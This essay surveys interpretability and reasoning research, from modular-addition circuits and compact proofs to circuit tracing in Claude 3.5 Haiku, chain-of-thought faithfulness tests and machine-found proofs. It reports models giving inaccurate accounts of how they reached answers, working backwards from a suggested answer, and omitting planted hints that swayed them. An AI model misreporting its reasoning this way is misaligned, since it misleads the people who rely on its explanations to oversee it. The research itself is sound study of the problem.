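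A network can also get the same answers by a different method. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add modulo 59 using the "pizza" algorithm rather than the "clock" algorithm of Nanda and colleagues. Such a network finds the point halfway along the straight line between the two numbers on the circle, measures the angle of that point from the centre, and doubles it. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the halfway point is at 205.7 degrees. Doubling this gives 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees. If the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, the halfway point is close to the centre and the scores are small. The networks compensate by also using frequencies twice as large.

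Yip and colleagues also explained how the neurons do the doubling. Each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of these areas approximates an integral proportional to cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), the required score. Nanda and colleagues had found the inputs and outputs of their neurons, but not how the neurons turned one into the other.

Either method could give a sound proof that 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7, but only one of the proofs would follow the steps that a given network takes. We can know, and even prove, that a network's answers are right without knowing which proof matches its mechanism.

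### From explanations to guarantees

The proof above shows that adding angles works, but the network only approximates the ideal scores. In the example with 7 numbers, the right answer's ideal score is 0.38 higher than any other, so it will still be the highest if every score is within 0.19 of its ideal value. Nanda and colleagues found that the ideal scores account for 95 per cent of the variation in the real network's scores. That figure is an average, so it does not guarantee the right answer to every sum.

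*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a more exact result about a two-layer network whose weights are perfect cosines with random starting angles. The probability that such a network answers correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons increases. The theorem applies to a trained network only to the extent that its weights fit this description. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a near-perfect match between theory and one neuron of a network that had learned a more complicated arithmetic task, but this does not show that the whole network matches the theory.

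The sure way to establish the network's accuracy is to run all 12,769 sums. This is a kind of proof, but it doesn't require knowing how the network adds, and it becomes impossible when there are too many inputs to check.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to use the mechanism to prove accuracy with less work. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks did this by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attended to. Each proof consisted of a program that calculates a figure from a network's weights and an argument that the network's true accuracy cannot be lower than that figure.

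There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers. Running the network on all of them took roughly 2⁴⁷ operations and established an average accuracy of 99.9 per cent. A proof that used the network's division into separate paths needed about four million times fewer operations and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95 per cent. Another proof used more of the mechanism and needed 16 times fewer operations than the first proof, but guaranteed only 70 per cent.

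The networks were just as accurate as before. The guarantees were weaker because the explanation left out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to allow for these combining in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases build up from one part of a network to the next, until the proof guarantees nothing.

These proofs can also be used to measure how well someone understands a network. If two explanations lead to equally short proofs, the one with the stronger guarantee has captured more of what the network does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test of how accurate and simple an explanation is. Yip and colleagues used a similar test for their rectangles. They could put an upper limit on the error without trying every pair of numbers, although they required only that the error be smaller than the quantity they were estimating.

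In 2026, Hadad and colleagues proved that a small part of a vision network agrees closely with the whole on selected images and every slight variation of them. This supports the explanation of what causes the network's output, but it does not show that the output is right, because a part could agree perfectly with a network that mistakes every cat for a dog.

The other project, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each network. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activity in all of a network's layers into a common set of features. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the researchers proved something useful about single layers, but their method guaranteed nothing about the whole model. They say it is not yet practical for large models.

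Better tools might solve the problem of size, but every guarantee also needs an exact definition of success. This is easy to write for addition but would be very hard to write for medical advice. If the definition were flawed, proving that a medical model met it would not show that the model's advice was good.

### Whose ground is the identity?

The trigonometric identity is part of our reason for accepting the network's answers, but it is less clear whether the identity is in any sense the network's reason for giving them.

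Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network's internal steps amount to an implicit explanation of its answers, which the researchers extract rather than invent. A critic could reply that a planet moves in an ellipse without having the equation of an ellipse as its reason. The network never states the identity and could not prove or doubt it.

But the identity describes how the network moves from the states that represent 3 and 5 to one that represents their sum, just as *modus tollens* describes how Luke moves from the bicycle to his conclusion about Drew. The network's premises, if it has any, are the states that represent 3 and 5, so we should not expect to find the identity among them. The Tortoise showed that a reasoner cannot always write its rule down as another premise. A child who carries the one usually cannot prove that carrying works either, but we still say that she worked out the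 sum.

If a teacher tells the child that her answer is wrong, however, she can check it another way and change her mind. The network runs once from input to output and has no means of checking its answer. Broome says that someone who follows a rule must be open to correction in this way, so on his account the network does not follow a rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who require only that a rule be built into the architecture, could more easily say that it does.

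The identity also helps explain why the network has these weights. If its neurons had used the two identities with their plus and minus signs swapped, they would have computed the angle for *a* − *b*. Given 3 and 5 modulo 7, the network would have answered 5 instead of 1, and training would have changed its weights. So Dretske's account of learning can cover a method that a mathematical truth justifies, even though that truth could not have been false.

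The network's structure determines how its 113 arbitrary input symbols combine, but not which numbers they stand for. This is a more serious reason to doubt that the network has grounds about numbers. If we doubled the number each symbol stands for, modulo 113, the symbols for 3, 5 and 8 would mean 6, 10 and 16, and every sum in the network's training would still be correct. People's use of the symbols might determine which numbers they stand for, as it does for a cash register.

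So the network relies on the rule in the sense that its states are connected as the identity requires, and training produced those connections because they gave correct sums. The proof that the rule is a good one comes from the people who studied the network, not from the network itself.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Tracing a sum through a full-sized language model is much harder. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did so with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method. Single neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers build a *replacement model*, which imitates the original using features that are easier to interpret. For Haiku they used 30 million features. They draw a graph of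 how the features influence one another on a particular prompt, then test it by changing features in the original model.

For example, the researchers had Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Someone who worked out the state first and then its capital would also change their answer if the state changed. The graph also showed a second route to "Austin" that skipped the intermediate step.

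For 36 + 59, the graph also has two main paths, but they do different jobs:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. It includes a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. It includes a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, which leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

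If the sum is less than 5 away from 92 and ends in 5, it must be 95, because 85 and 105 are too far away. The two results therefore support the answer together, although neither would be enough alone. This justification is weaker than the one for the modular network, because nobody has proved that Haiku's estimate is always close enough for the last digit to determine the answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced its original answer in this conversation and found the same features as before.

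The reply is a good ground-consequent explanation, since anyone who follows its steps can see that the sum is 95. But it seems to be mostly wrong about how Haiku produced the answer. The last-digit path does combine 6 with 9, as described, but the graph shows a rough estimate in place of the carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a different process. If so, its explanations need not match how it adds.

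People also ask "How did you get that?" when they want to be shown that an answer is right. A teacher who asked for that reason would accept the reply, which contains nothing false about arithmetic. She would be misled only if she took it as a description of how Haiku had done the sum.

The last-digit feature was also active in texts that do not look like sums, which gave the researchers further evidence about what it does. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The last digit changed to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9, which fits the researchers' interpretation of the feature. But they ran this test on the journal reference, not on 36 + 59, so it supports their account of that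 sum only indirectly.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. Even in those cases, the method captures only a small fraction of the mechanism. The replacement model does not reproduce all of the original's activity, and the graphs do not explain why the model moves information from one word to another as it does.

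These limits affect the claim that Haiku did not carry the 1, because a method that shows only part of a mechanism could miss a carrying step. The two paths can explain the answer without a carrying step, but the Dallas example shows that a model can use more than one route at once. Researchers could look for a hidden carrying step by disrupting the estimate of the sum's size and checking whether the model still answers 95.

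## Language models that write out their reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59 only after answering, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. Many newer models write pages of working before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. This text could help produce the answer, as written working helps a child through a long sum.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Everything the model has written is therefore part of the input for what it writes later. If it has written that 85 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, it can use that result without working it out again, but it might also not use that line and get the answer some other way.

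### How developers train a reasoning model

In 2022 researchers found that language models did better at simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. Developers then trained models to write such steps without being told to. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI's o1 was the first of these *reasoning models*, in 2024.

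Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the training with the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

1. The developers collect many problems whose answers a program can check.
2. The model writes attempts at each problem, each with a chain of thought followed by an answer.
3. The program checks the answers and ignores the chains of thought.
4. A procedure called reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely and attempts like the failures less likely.

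An attempt that reaches the right answer through a mistake earns the same reward as one without mistakes. The procedure also shares the reward equally among all the tokens in an attempt, so a useless sentence gets as much credit as the crucial one. Training therefore favours any text that tends to come before right answers. This includes sound reasoning, but the procedure doesn't require the reasoning to be sound. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought, and DeepSeek added further training to make them readable.

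### Two questions about every step

Suppose a model has to work out when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9.40 and takes 85 minutes. It writes a few lines of reasoning and correctly answers 11.05. We can check whether each line supports the answer by doing the arithmetic. To learn whether a line also helped produce the answer, we have to find out what the model would have answered if that line had been different.

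| | Helped produce the answer | Did not help produce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Supports the answer** | "85 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes." If a researcher changes 25 to 35, the model answers 11.15. | "Check: from 9.40 to 11.05 is 85 minutes." If a researcher changes the numbers in this line, the model still answers 11.05. |
| **Does not support it** | "The last answer was 11.05 too." Without this line, the model answers 10.25. | "Trains are often late." Without this line, the model still answers 11.05. |

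Ruth's thought about the empty chair belongs in the top left of the table, and Tom's in the top right. His dream belongs in the bottom left, because it produced his belief without supporting it.

A line in the top left meets the coincidence requirement. But as Helen's fright at the empty chair showed, something can both support and cause a belief without the believer inferring anything. So it matters that the model's answer changes to 11.15, the time the altered line implies, rather than to some other time.

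*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what produced the answer. A chain of thought can be unfaithful by including lines that had no effect on the answer, like the check in the top right, or by leaving out something that affected it.

### Hints that the chain of thought leaves out

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning omits a cause of its answer by planting one. In 2025 Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one of the options. Whenever the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), it did so in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so lack of space does not explain the omission. Chen and colleagues also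 found that reinforcement learning could make a model use hints more often while its chains of thought mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions, 300 from a general test covering 57 academic subjects and 198 from a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as changing the answer if the model switched to the hinted option. He then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the chain of thought showed that the answer depended on the hint.

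One of the six hints added no text and simply moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It produced only 186 switches in 5,976 runs, which suggests that few switches happen by chance. The five written hints produced 10,276 switches, in about a third of the runs:

| What the hint claimed | Share of switches in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
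| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question gave this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this option | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models differed widely. The figure was 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which came out in December 2025. It was 68.3 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and 73.1 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5, both of which Young describes as flagships of late 2025 and early 2026. So the effect Chen and colleagues reported also occurs in models from around the start of 2026, though less often than in the two models they tested.

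These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young's figure for R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues. He thinks this is partly because his hints were more explicit and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. He also scored the chains with a looser method that usually counted any mention of the hint as acknowledgement. By that measure, the models acknowledged the professor's opinion in 97.3 per cent of cases, compared with 53.9 per cent on the stricter one. So in roughly four cases out of ten, the chain of thought seems to have mentioned the professor's opinion and then argued for the same option as if the opinion had made no difference.

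A model that follows a hint may still have grounds for its answer. A professor's opinion is some evidence, and a stolen answer key would be very good evidence if genuine. But if the model's chain of thought argues only from chemistry, readers will not learn that the hint, rather than the chemistry, made the difference to its answer.

Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. In another 11.8 per cent, neither mentioned it. Young, who found a similar gap, takes this to mean that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that a short answer omits most of the chain of thought, whether or not it concerns a hint.

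Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes chains of thought more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models were much more likely than other models to mention the cues that had swayed them, and suggested that rewards for correct answers might be the reason. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted such training gave models any incentive to be faithful. Both could be right, because training might make a model mention more of what affects it without rewarding it for doing so.

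### Working backwards from the answer

A chain of thought can be misleading even if it contains every number the model used. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round the result down to a whole number. They added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 was 4, so the answer was 4. The researchers traced the computation and found that the 0.8 came from the suggested answer. Haiku had in effect divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would give 4.

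The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. In its written reasoning, Haiku uses 0.8 as the ground for answering 4, but the 4 in the question helped produce the 0.8. If Ruth is right, her grandfather's illness also explains her evidence for it, whereas Haiku's 0.8 existed only because someone had suggested 4.

A reader could have caught this error with a calculator. If the suggested answer had been right, every step in the chain of thought might have been correct, and nothing in the text would have shown that the model had worked backwards from that answer.

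A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may still have helped produce the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint could work. It might lead the model into reasoning it would otherwise reject as obviously flawed, or slightly bias one sentence after another. It might also affect how the model sets out the problem at the start or weighs the evidence at the end. Researchers can tell these apart by cutting the chain of thought off at different points, having the model continue it many times from each, and comparing the answers, a method called resampling. If the hint works by biasing the sentences, each sentence may help produce the next, and the whole argument may help produce the answer, even though the hint is the reason the model argued that way.

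### What happens when researchers change the text

Writing out reasons can affect an answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models made choices about affordable housing. Between a fifth and more than a third of the choices changed when researchers asked for the reasons first. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into the model's own chain of thought. One insertion was an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer because he was human and the model hated humans. Another gave the milder reason that pseudo-scientific groups had taken up his name. The insertions influenced the answers, but the models did not acknowledge this.

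These experiments show that the text can matter, but not how much of it does. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step separately. They stop the chain of thought just after a step, add the words "The final result is", and record how probable the model's original answer now is. They compare this with the probability after they have slightly changed the numbers in the step. They make the comparison twice, once with the earlier steps as the model wrote them and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too. The step's score is the average size of the two differences:

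TTS = ½ ( |*p*₁ − *p*₁′| + |*p*₀ − *p*₀′| )

TTS stands for "True-Thinking Score". When the earlier steps are intact, *p*₁ is the probability with the original step and *p*₁′ is the probability with the altered step. The corresponding probabilities when the earlier steps have been altered are *p*₀ and *p*₀′.

A step can be doing something even if another step would have been enough, like the empty chair if Ruth had also heard her grandfather coughing. The score therefore averages two comparisons. Suppose that the probability of 11.05 is 0.98 after the line about 1 hour 25 minutes, and 0.96 if we change only that line. This small drop alone would suggest that the line hardly matters. If we change the earlier lines too, the probability might be 0.60 with the correct line and 0.20 with the altered one. The two differences are 0.02 and 0.40, so the score is 0.21.

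Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it alters the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The researchers added these recent open-weight models after the paper first appeared in October 2025. Nemotron did almost as well when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but it quickly got worse when they deleted the highest-scoring ones.

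Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. A check that confirms a right answer doesn't change it, even if the same check might have corrected a wrong one. So Zhao and colleagues also looked at what happened when they introduced errors into the earlier steps. In one example, the chain of thought still contained a correct check, but the model gave the wrong answer anyway. In another, the model used the check and got the right answer.

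The score leaves out a step's effect on later steps, because the researchers ask for the answer straight after the step. If a model writes "Let's count the hours separately" and does the rest of the problem that way, the line could determine the whole method and still score close to zero. Some of the 30 to 60 per cent of steps that contribute little directly to the answer may therefore contribute indirectly.

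### Dots and borrowed mazes

The text might also help even if its meaning is of no use. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. The network runs once for every token, so even a dot gives it another round of calculation. The finding shows that extra text can help a model without containing any reasons. But it is an early result about models trained for the purpose, and it does not show that a reasoning model would do as well if we replaced its words with dots.

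Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied the question with small models that solve mazes. They chose mazes because a program can check every step, which nobody can do reliably for pages of ordinary English. They solved 500,000 mazes, each a grid of 30 by 30 squares, with A\*, a standard search method that keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes the one with the lowest estimated total distance from start to goal. They recorded each time the program added a square to the list or finished with one. They then trained a model with about 380 million parameters to write this kind of record before giving the route.

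They trained a second model on the same mazes and the same correct routes, but gave each maze the search record of a different maze. They also trained a third model on routes alone. On new mazes of the type used in training, the results were:

| What the model learned to write before the route | Correct routes | Valid records among the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | – |
| The right maze's search record | 79.9% | 97.7% |
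| Another maze's search record | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on other mazes' records never wrote a valid record, but it did slightly better than the model trained on correct records. It also solved 11.7 per cent of open, cave-like layouts unlike those in training, while the model trained on correct records solved none. In a similar experiment that used a different kind of maze for training, the model trained on other mazes' records solved 95.4 per cent of the cave-like layouts and the model trained on correct records solved 62.1 per cent.

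In this experiment, the researchers replaced correct traces with irrelevant ones in the training data, rather than giving irrelevant traces to a model trained on correct ones when it had to answer. The usual summary, that the replacement did no harm, is easy to misunderstand on this point. Accuracy fell when only some of the training traces were irrelevant, and rose again as nearly all of them became irrelevant. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than meaning.

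The experiment shows that a model can benefit from intermediate text that doesn't make sense. It doesn't show that a model trained on correct records ignores their meaning, because two networks can get the same answers in different ways, as the networks that add numbers on a circle do. The model trained on correct records might follow them, while the other model benefits from its records in a way that doesn't depend on what they mean.

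Some evidence suggests that even the first model did not follow its records closely. On harder mazes, only about half of its correct routes came with a valid record. This standard is strict, since one slip anywhere in a long record makes it invalid. But in the models trained on the other kind of maze, reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the route raised the share of correct routes from 40.8 to 63.7 per cent on one test, while the share of those routes with a valid record fell from 89.0 to 52.1 per cent.

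Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned a larger existing model, Qwen3 8B. The experiments with hints and altered steps have been repeated on the large reasoning models of 2026, but this report cites no published repetition of the experiments with dots and mazes on those models.

### The dispute over whether this is reasoning

Kambhampati, who leads the group behind the maze experiments, thinks researchers should stop calling such text reasoning or thinking. He and his colleagues argued this at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in 2026. They accept that writing intermediate text makes models more accurate, but deny that it reliably shows how the model reached its answer. They ask whether the prompt and the text together lead to the solution in some logical way, beyond making certain next words more probable.

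They suggest instead that the text is an addition to the prompt. Some extra text may make the model more likely to solve a given problem, and training teaches the model to supply that text. The text doesn't have to make sense to a reader. In his interview with Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory.

His group has a practical reason for objecting to the usual terms. In one of their experiments, people who could not check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the chain of thought or a summary of it. In another, R1's chains of thought were the most useful for training smaller models, and people rated them the hardest to interpret.

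The maze results support Kambhampati's suggestion that the words hardly matter, but the work of Zhao and colleagues counts partly against it. The model could lose half its steps with almost no harm or fail quickly, depending on which steps the researchers deleted. A better conclusion from both sets of experiments is that a chain of thought can contain both steps that the model uses and steps that it does not, and that the two may look the same to a reader.

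Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that when a model writes "aha", nothing has changed inside it except that its input is now one token longer. This conclusion is premature, because the network's internal numbers change as it processes each token, and researchers could investigate whether they changed in some important way just before the "aha".

Researchers at Apple found that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles above a certain difficulty. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in Quanta Magazine that this weakness came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have it. He may well be right about those puzzles, but his reply does not answer Kambhampati's point, because a model that solves harder puzzles could still write text that plays little part in solving them.

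Bubeck also said that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and he invited people to read the chain of thought behind its solution to a well-known geometry problem in May 2026. OpenAI had released only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the full chains of thought of their leading models, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on them. The evidence that newer models still write idle steps or omit hints therefore comes from open-weight models.

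Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, object on more general grounds to calling what models do reasoning. They discuss *abduction*, which means inferring a cause from its effects, as when we come home to a wet lawn and conclude that it has rained. Ruth's inference about her grandfather is an example. They say that a language model produces likely continuations of a text, and that these look like abduction because the people who wrote the training data reason this way. Telling the model to think step by step makes it imitate written reasoning, which tends to come before correct answers. On their view, the model proposes explanations but does not test them against reality.

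A model produces likely continuations, but this doesn't tell us how it works out which continuations are likely. An engineer can correctly describe an adder in terms of voltages, and the circuit still adds. When Haiku completed the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it produced a likely next word partly by using an internal representation of Texas. Floridi and colleagues have a stronger point when they say that a model does not check its explanations against the world unless someone connects it to other systems. But Ruth also drew a conclusion without going upstairs to check on her grandfather.

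### Reasons at the level of content

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) defends models against the complaint that they cannot explain themselves. He thinks the complaint confuses explaining an answer with tracing the mechanism behind it. When we ask people why they said something, we want reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, not a report on their nerve cells. A model can often provide such reasons. He says neither people nor models have direct access to their own mechanisms.

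This is close to Anscombe's view that causes and grounds are answers to different questions, and it is a good defence of Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59, which correctly shows why the sum is 95.

The defence does not work for the hint experiments. "The professor chose B" is a reason at the level of content, and it could appear in a chain of thought without a description of the model's internal numbers. If the professor's opinion changed the answer but the chain of thought contains only arguments from chemistry, it gives the wrong reason rather than just leaving out the mechanism. As with Davidson's man who poisoned Charles, which reason was the real one depends on what caused the result, even if the reason itself is not a mechanism.

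Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies a different standard, from the philosopher Robert Brandom. On Brandom's account, someone who gives a reason takes on a commitment, and has to repair or withdraw it if it conflicts with something else. Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, then told it to suppose that research had contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but he thought it did not clearly take back what it had said. He concludes that people can use such explanations when they reason, but that the model is not yet clearly taking part as a reasoner. This was one conversation about one answer, so it illustrates the standard more than it tests models against it.

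### Why a transcript cannot settle what caused an answer

If an explanation leaves out a hint, the computation that wrote the explanation may never have used the hint and may have produced a plausible story from the answer alone. Or it may have used the hint without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that the transcript would be the same in either case, so collecting more transcripts cannot show which happened.

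He tested explanations that models gave after answering, not chains of thought. He gave them multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Over 2,116 questions, this made three small models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. He then asked each model why it had chosen the option, ending the prompt with "Because". In three of the four models he tested, at most 1.8 per cent of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and in the fourth, 6.4 per cent did.

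Having established that the expert's opinion was a cause of the answers, Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models to see whether the explanations made use of it. Researchers commonly rely on three kinds of evidence for such a claim. He argues that each can be misleading and needs its own comparison:

- A few components of the network may account for most of the effect. But some components matter for almost any fluent text, so researchers should check whether other components that are equally important in general would account for as much.
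- Copying internal activity from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation may change the explanation. But any foreign activity might do that, so they should also copy activity from a run in which the expert chose a different option.
- It may be possible to read off from the network's activity which option the expert chose. But the network may contain this information without using it. Researchers should alter the activity that carries it, and compare the effect with that of an equally large alteration that has nothing to do with the expert.

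In each case, only the difference between the real effect and the effect in the comparison counts as evidence for the claim. None of the three kinds of evidence passed in the three main models. In the most striking failure, he found a pattern of activity that predicted the expert's choice very well, and altering it had the largest effect in the study. He then repeated the procedure with scrambled labels for which option the expert had chosen, and the resulting meaningless pattern produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect.

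The fourth model passed one of the tests, but that might be because the real alteration and the comparison differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the evidence does not establish that the explanations used the expert's opinion. They might still have used it in some way he did not test.

Looking at what a model attends to would not settle the question either. *How LLMs Might Think* considers whether the model's attention mechanism, which gives more weight to some parts of the text than to others, might be how reasons influence it. But we would have to know whether the model was making an inference before we could say that this was the right kind of attention.

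Zhao and colleagues have taken a step towards internal evidence about chains of thought. They compared the network's activity on high-scoring and low-scoring steps and calculated the average difference. They could make the model use a step it would otherwise have ignored by adding this difference to the activity on that step, and could make it ignore a step it would otherwise have used by subtracting the difference. So something inside the network affects whether it uses what it has written. By Eftekharizadeh's standard, we would also want to know how much effect a difference calculated from scrambled scores could have.

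In a good test of the model with the train timetable, researchers would leave the written line about 1 hour 25 minutes as it is, but replace the internal activity that represents 1 hour 25 minutes with the activity that represents 1 hour 35 minutes. Separately, as a control, they would make a change of the same size that did not represent any length of time. If the answer moved to 11.15 after the replacement and stayed at 11.05 after the control, that would be good evidence that the model had worked out the arrival time from the length of the journey.

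## Proofs written by machines: checking the grounds without knowing the cause

Researchers have to interfere with a model's internal activity to find out how it worked out when a train arrives, but a passenger can simply check the arithmetic. Mathematicians can now likewise check models' proofs of results that no human had proved. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had settled the *unit distance problem*, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

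The problem is how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart if we place *n* points on a plane. A hundred points spaced 1 apart in a row give 99 such pairs, and a ten-by-ten square grid with the same spacing gives 180. In general, a row gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2*n*.

A grid can have more pairs of points at distance 1 if we shrink it. With a spacing of 1, a point well inside the grid has four others at distance 1, but twelve at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those twelve are at distance 1. Larger grids contain distances that occur in more directions. Erdős chose among these distances to make the number of pairs grow like *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*), where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so this is only slightly faster than *n*.

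Erdős conjectured that nothing could do much better. As the blog Computational Complexity (2026) states it, the conjecture is that the largest possible number of pairs is at most a constant times *n*^(1 + ε), for every ε above zero. The best upper bound anyone had proved, dating from 1984, was a constant times *n*^(4/3).

The model disproved the conjecture by showing that there is a fixed number δ above zero such that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement would be invisible in a drawing, since the factor *n*^0.014 is only about 1.2 for a million points and about 25 for 10¹⁰⁰ points. But the factor grows without limit, which is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture.

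The proof treats points of the grid as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. It then replaces this number system with more complicated ones whose symmetries produce many more differences of length 1. Number theorists already had the tools to show that such systems exist, but were surprised to find them useful here.

### Who checked it, and what they could see

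Nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, give what they call a "human-verified" version of the proof in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). This version is shorter, simpler and slightly more general than the model's, and anyone with the right training can follow it.

Nobody outside OpenAI can follow how the model found the proof. The company released only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, and even the raw text might have left out what produced the proof. But this gives a number theorist no reason to doubt the result, just as readers of Anscombe's printed book need not know how the press works. OpenAI also measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing, but even a low success rate would not count against the attempt that succeeded.

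Proofs are a special case in which we can ignore what caused the reasoning. If a conclusion follows from its premises, it still follows whatever else is true and whatever led someone to write it down.

A proof does not show where it came from, however. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found solutions in published papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed. Checking the solutions would not have exposed the mistake, which was about their origin. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland gives related advice about OpenAI's later results. He recommends treating any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one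 attempt as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat it.

### What a proof assistant checks

Few problems attract nine experts willing to rewrite a machine's proof. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The one OpenAI uses is Lean. To prove in Lean that A equals C if both equal B, someone could write the following:

1. Assume that A = B, and call this *h*₁.
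2. Assume that C = B, and call this *h*₂.
3. Turn *h*₂ round to get B = C.
4. Join *h*₁ to the result to get A = C.

A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks each step against a fixed list of rules. Two equations can be joined only if the first ends with the term that the second begins with. At the last step, the kernel finds B in both places. If the writer had forgotten to reverse *h*₂, the kernel would have found B in one place and C in the other, and Lean would have rejected the proof.

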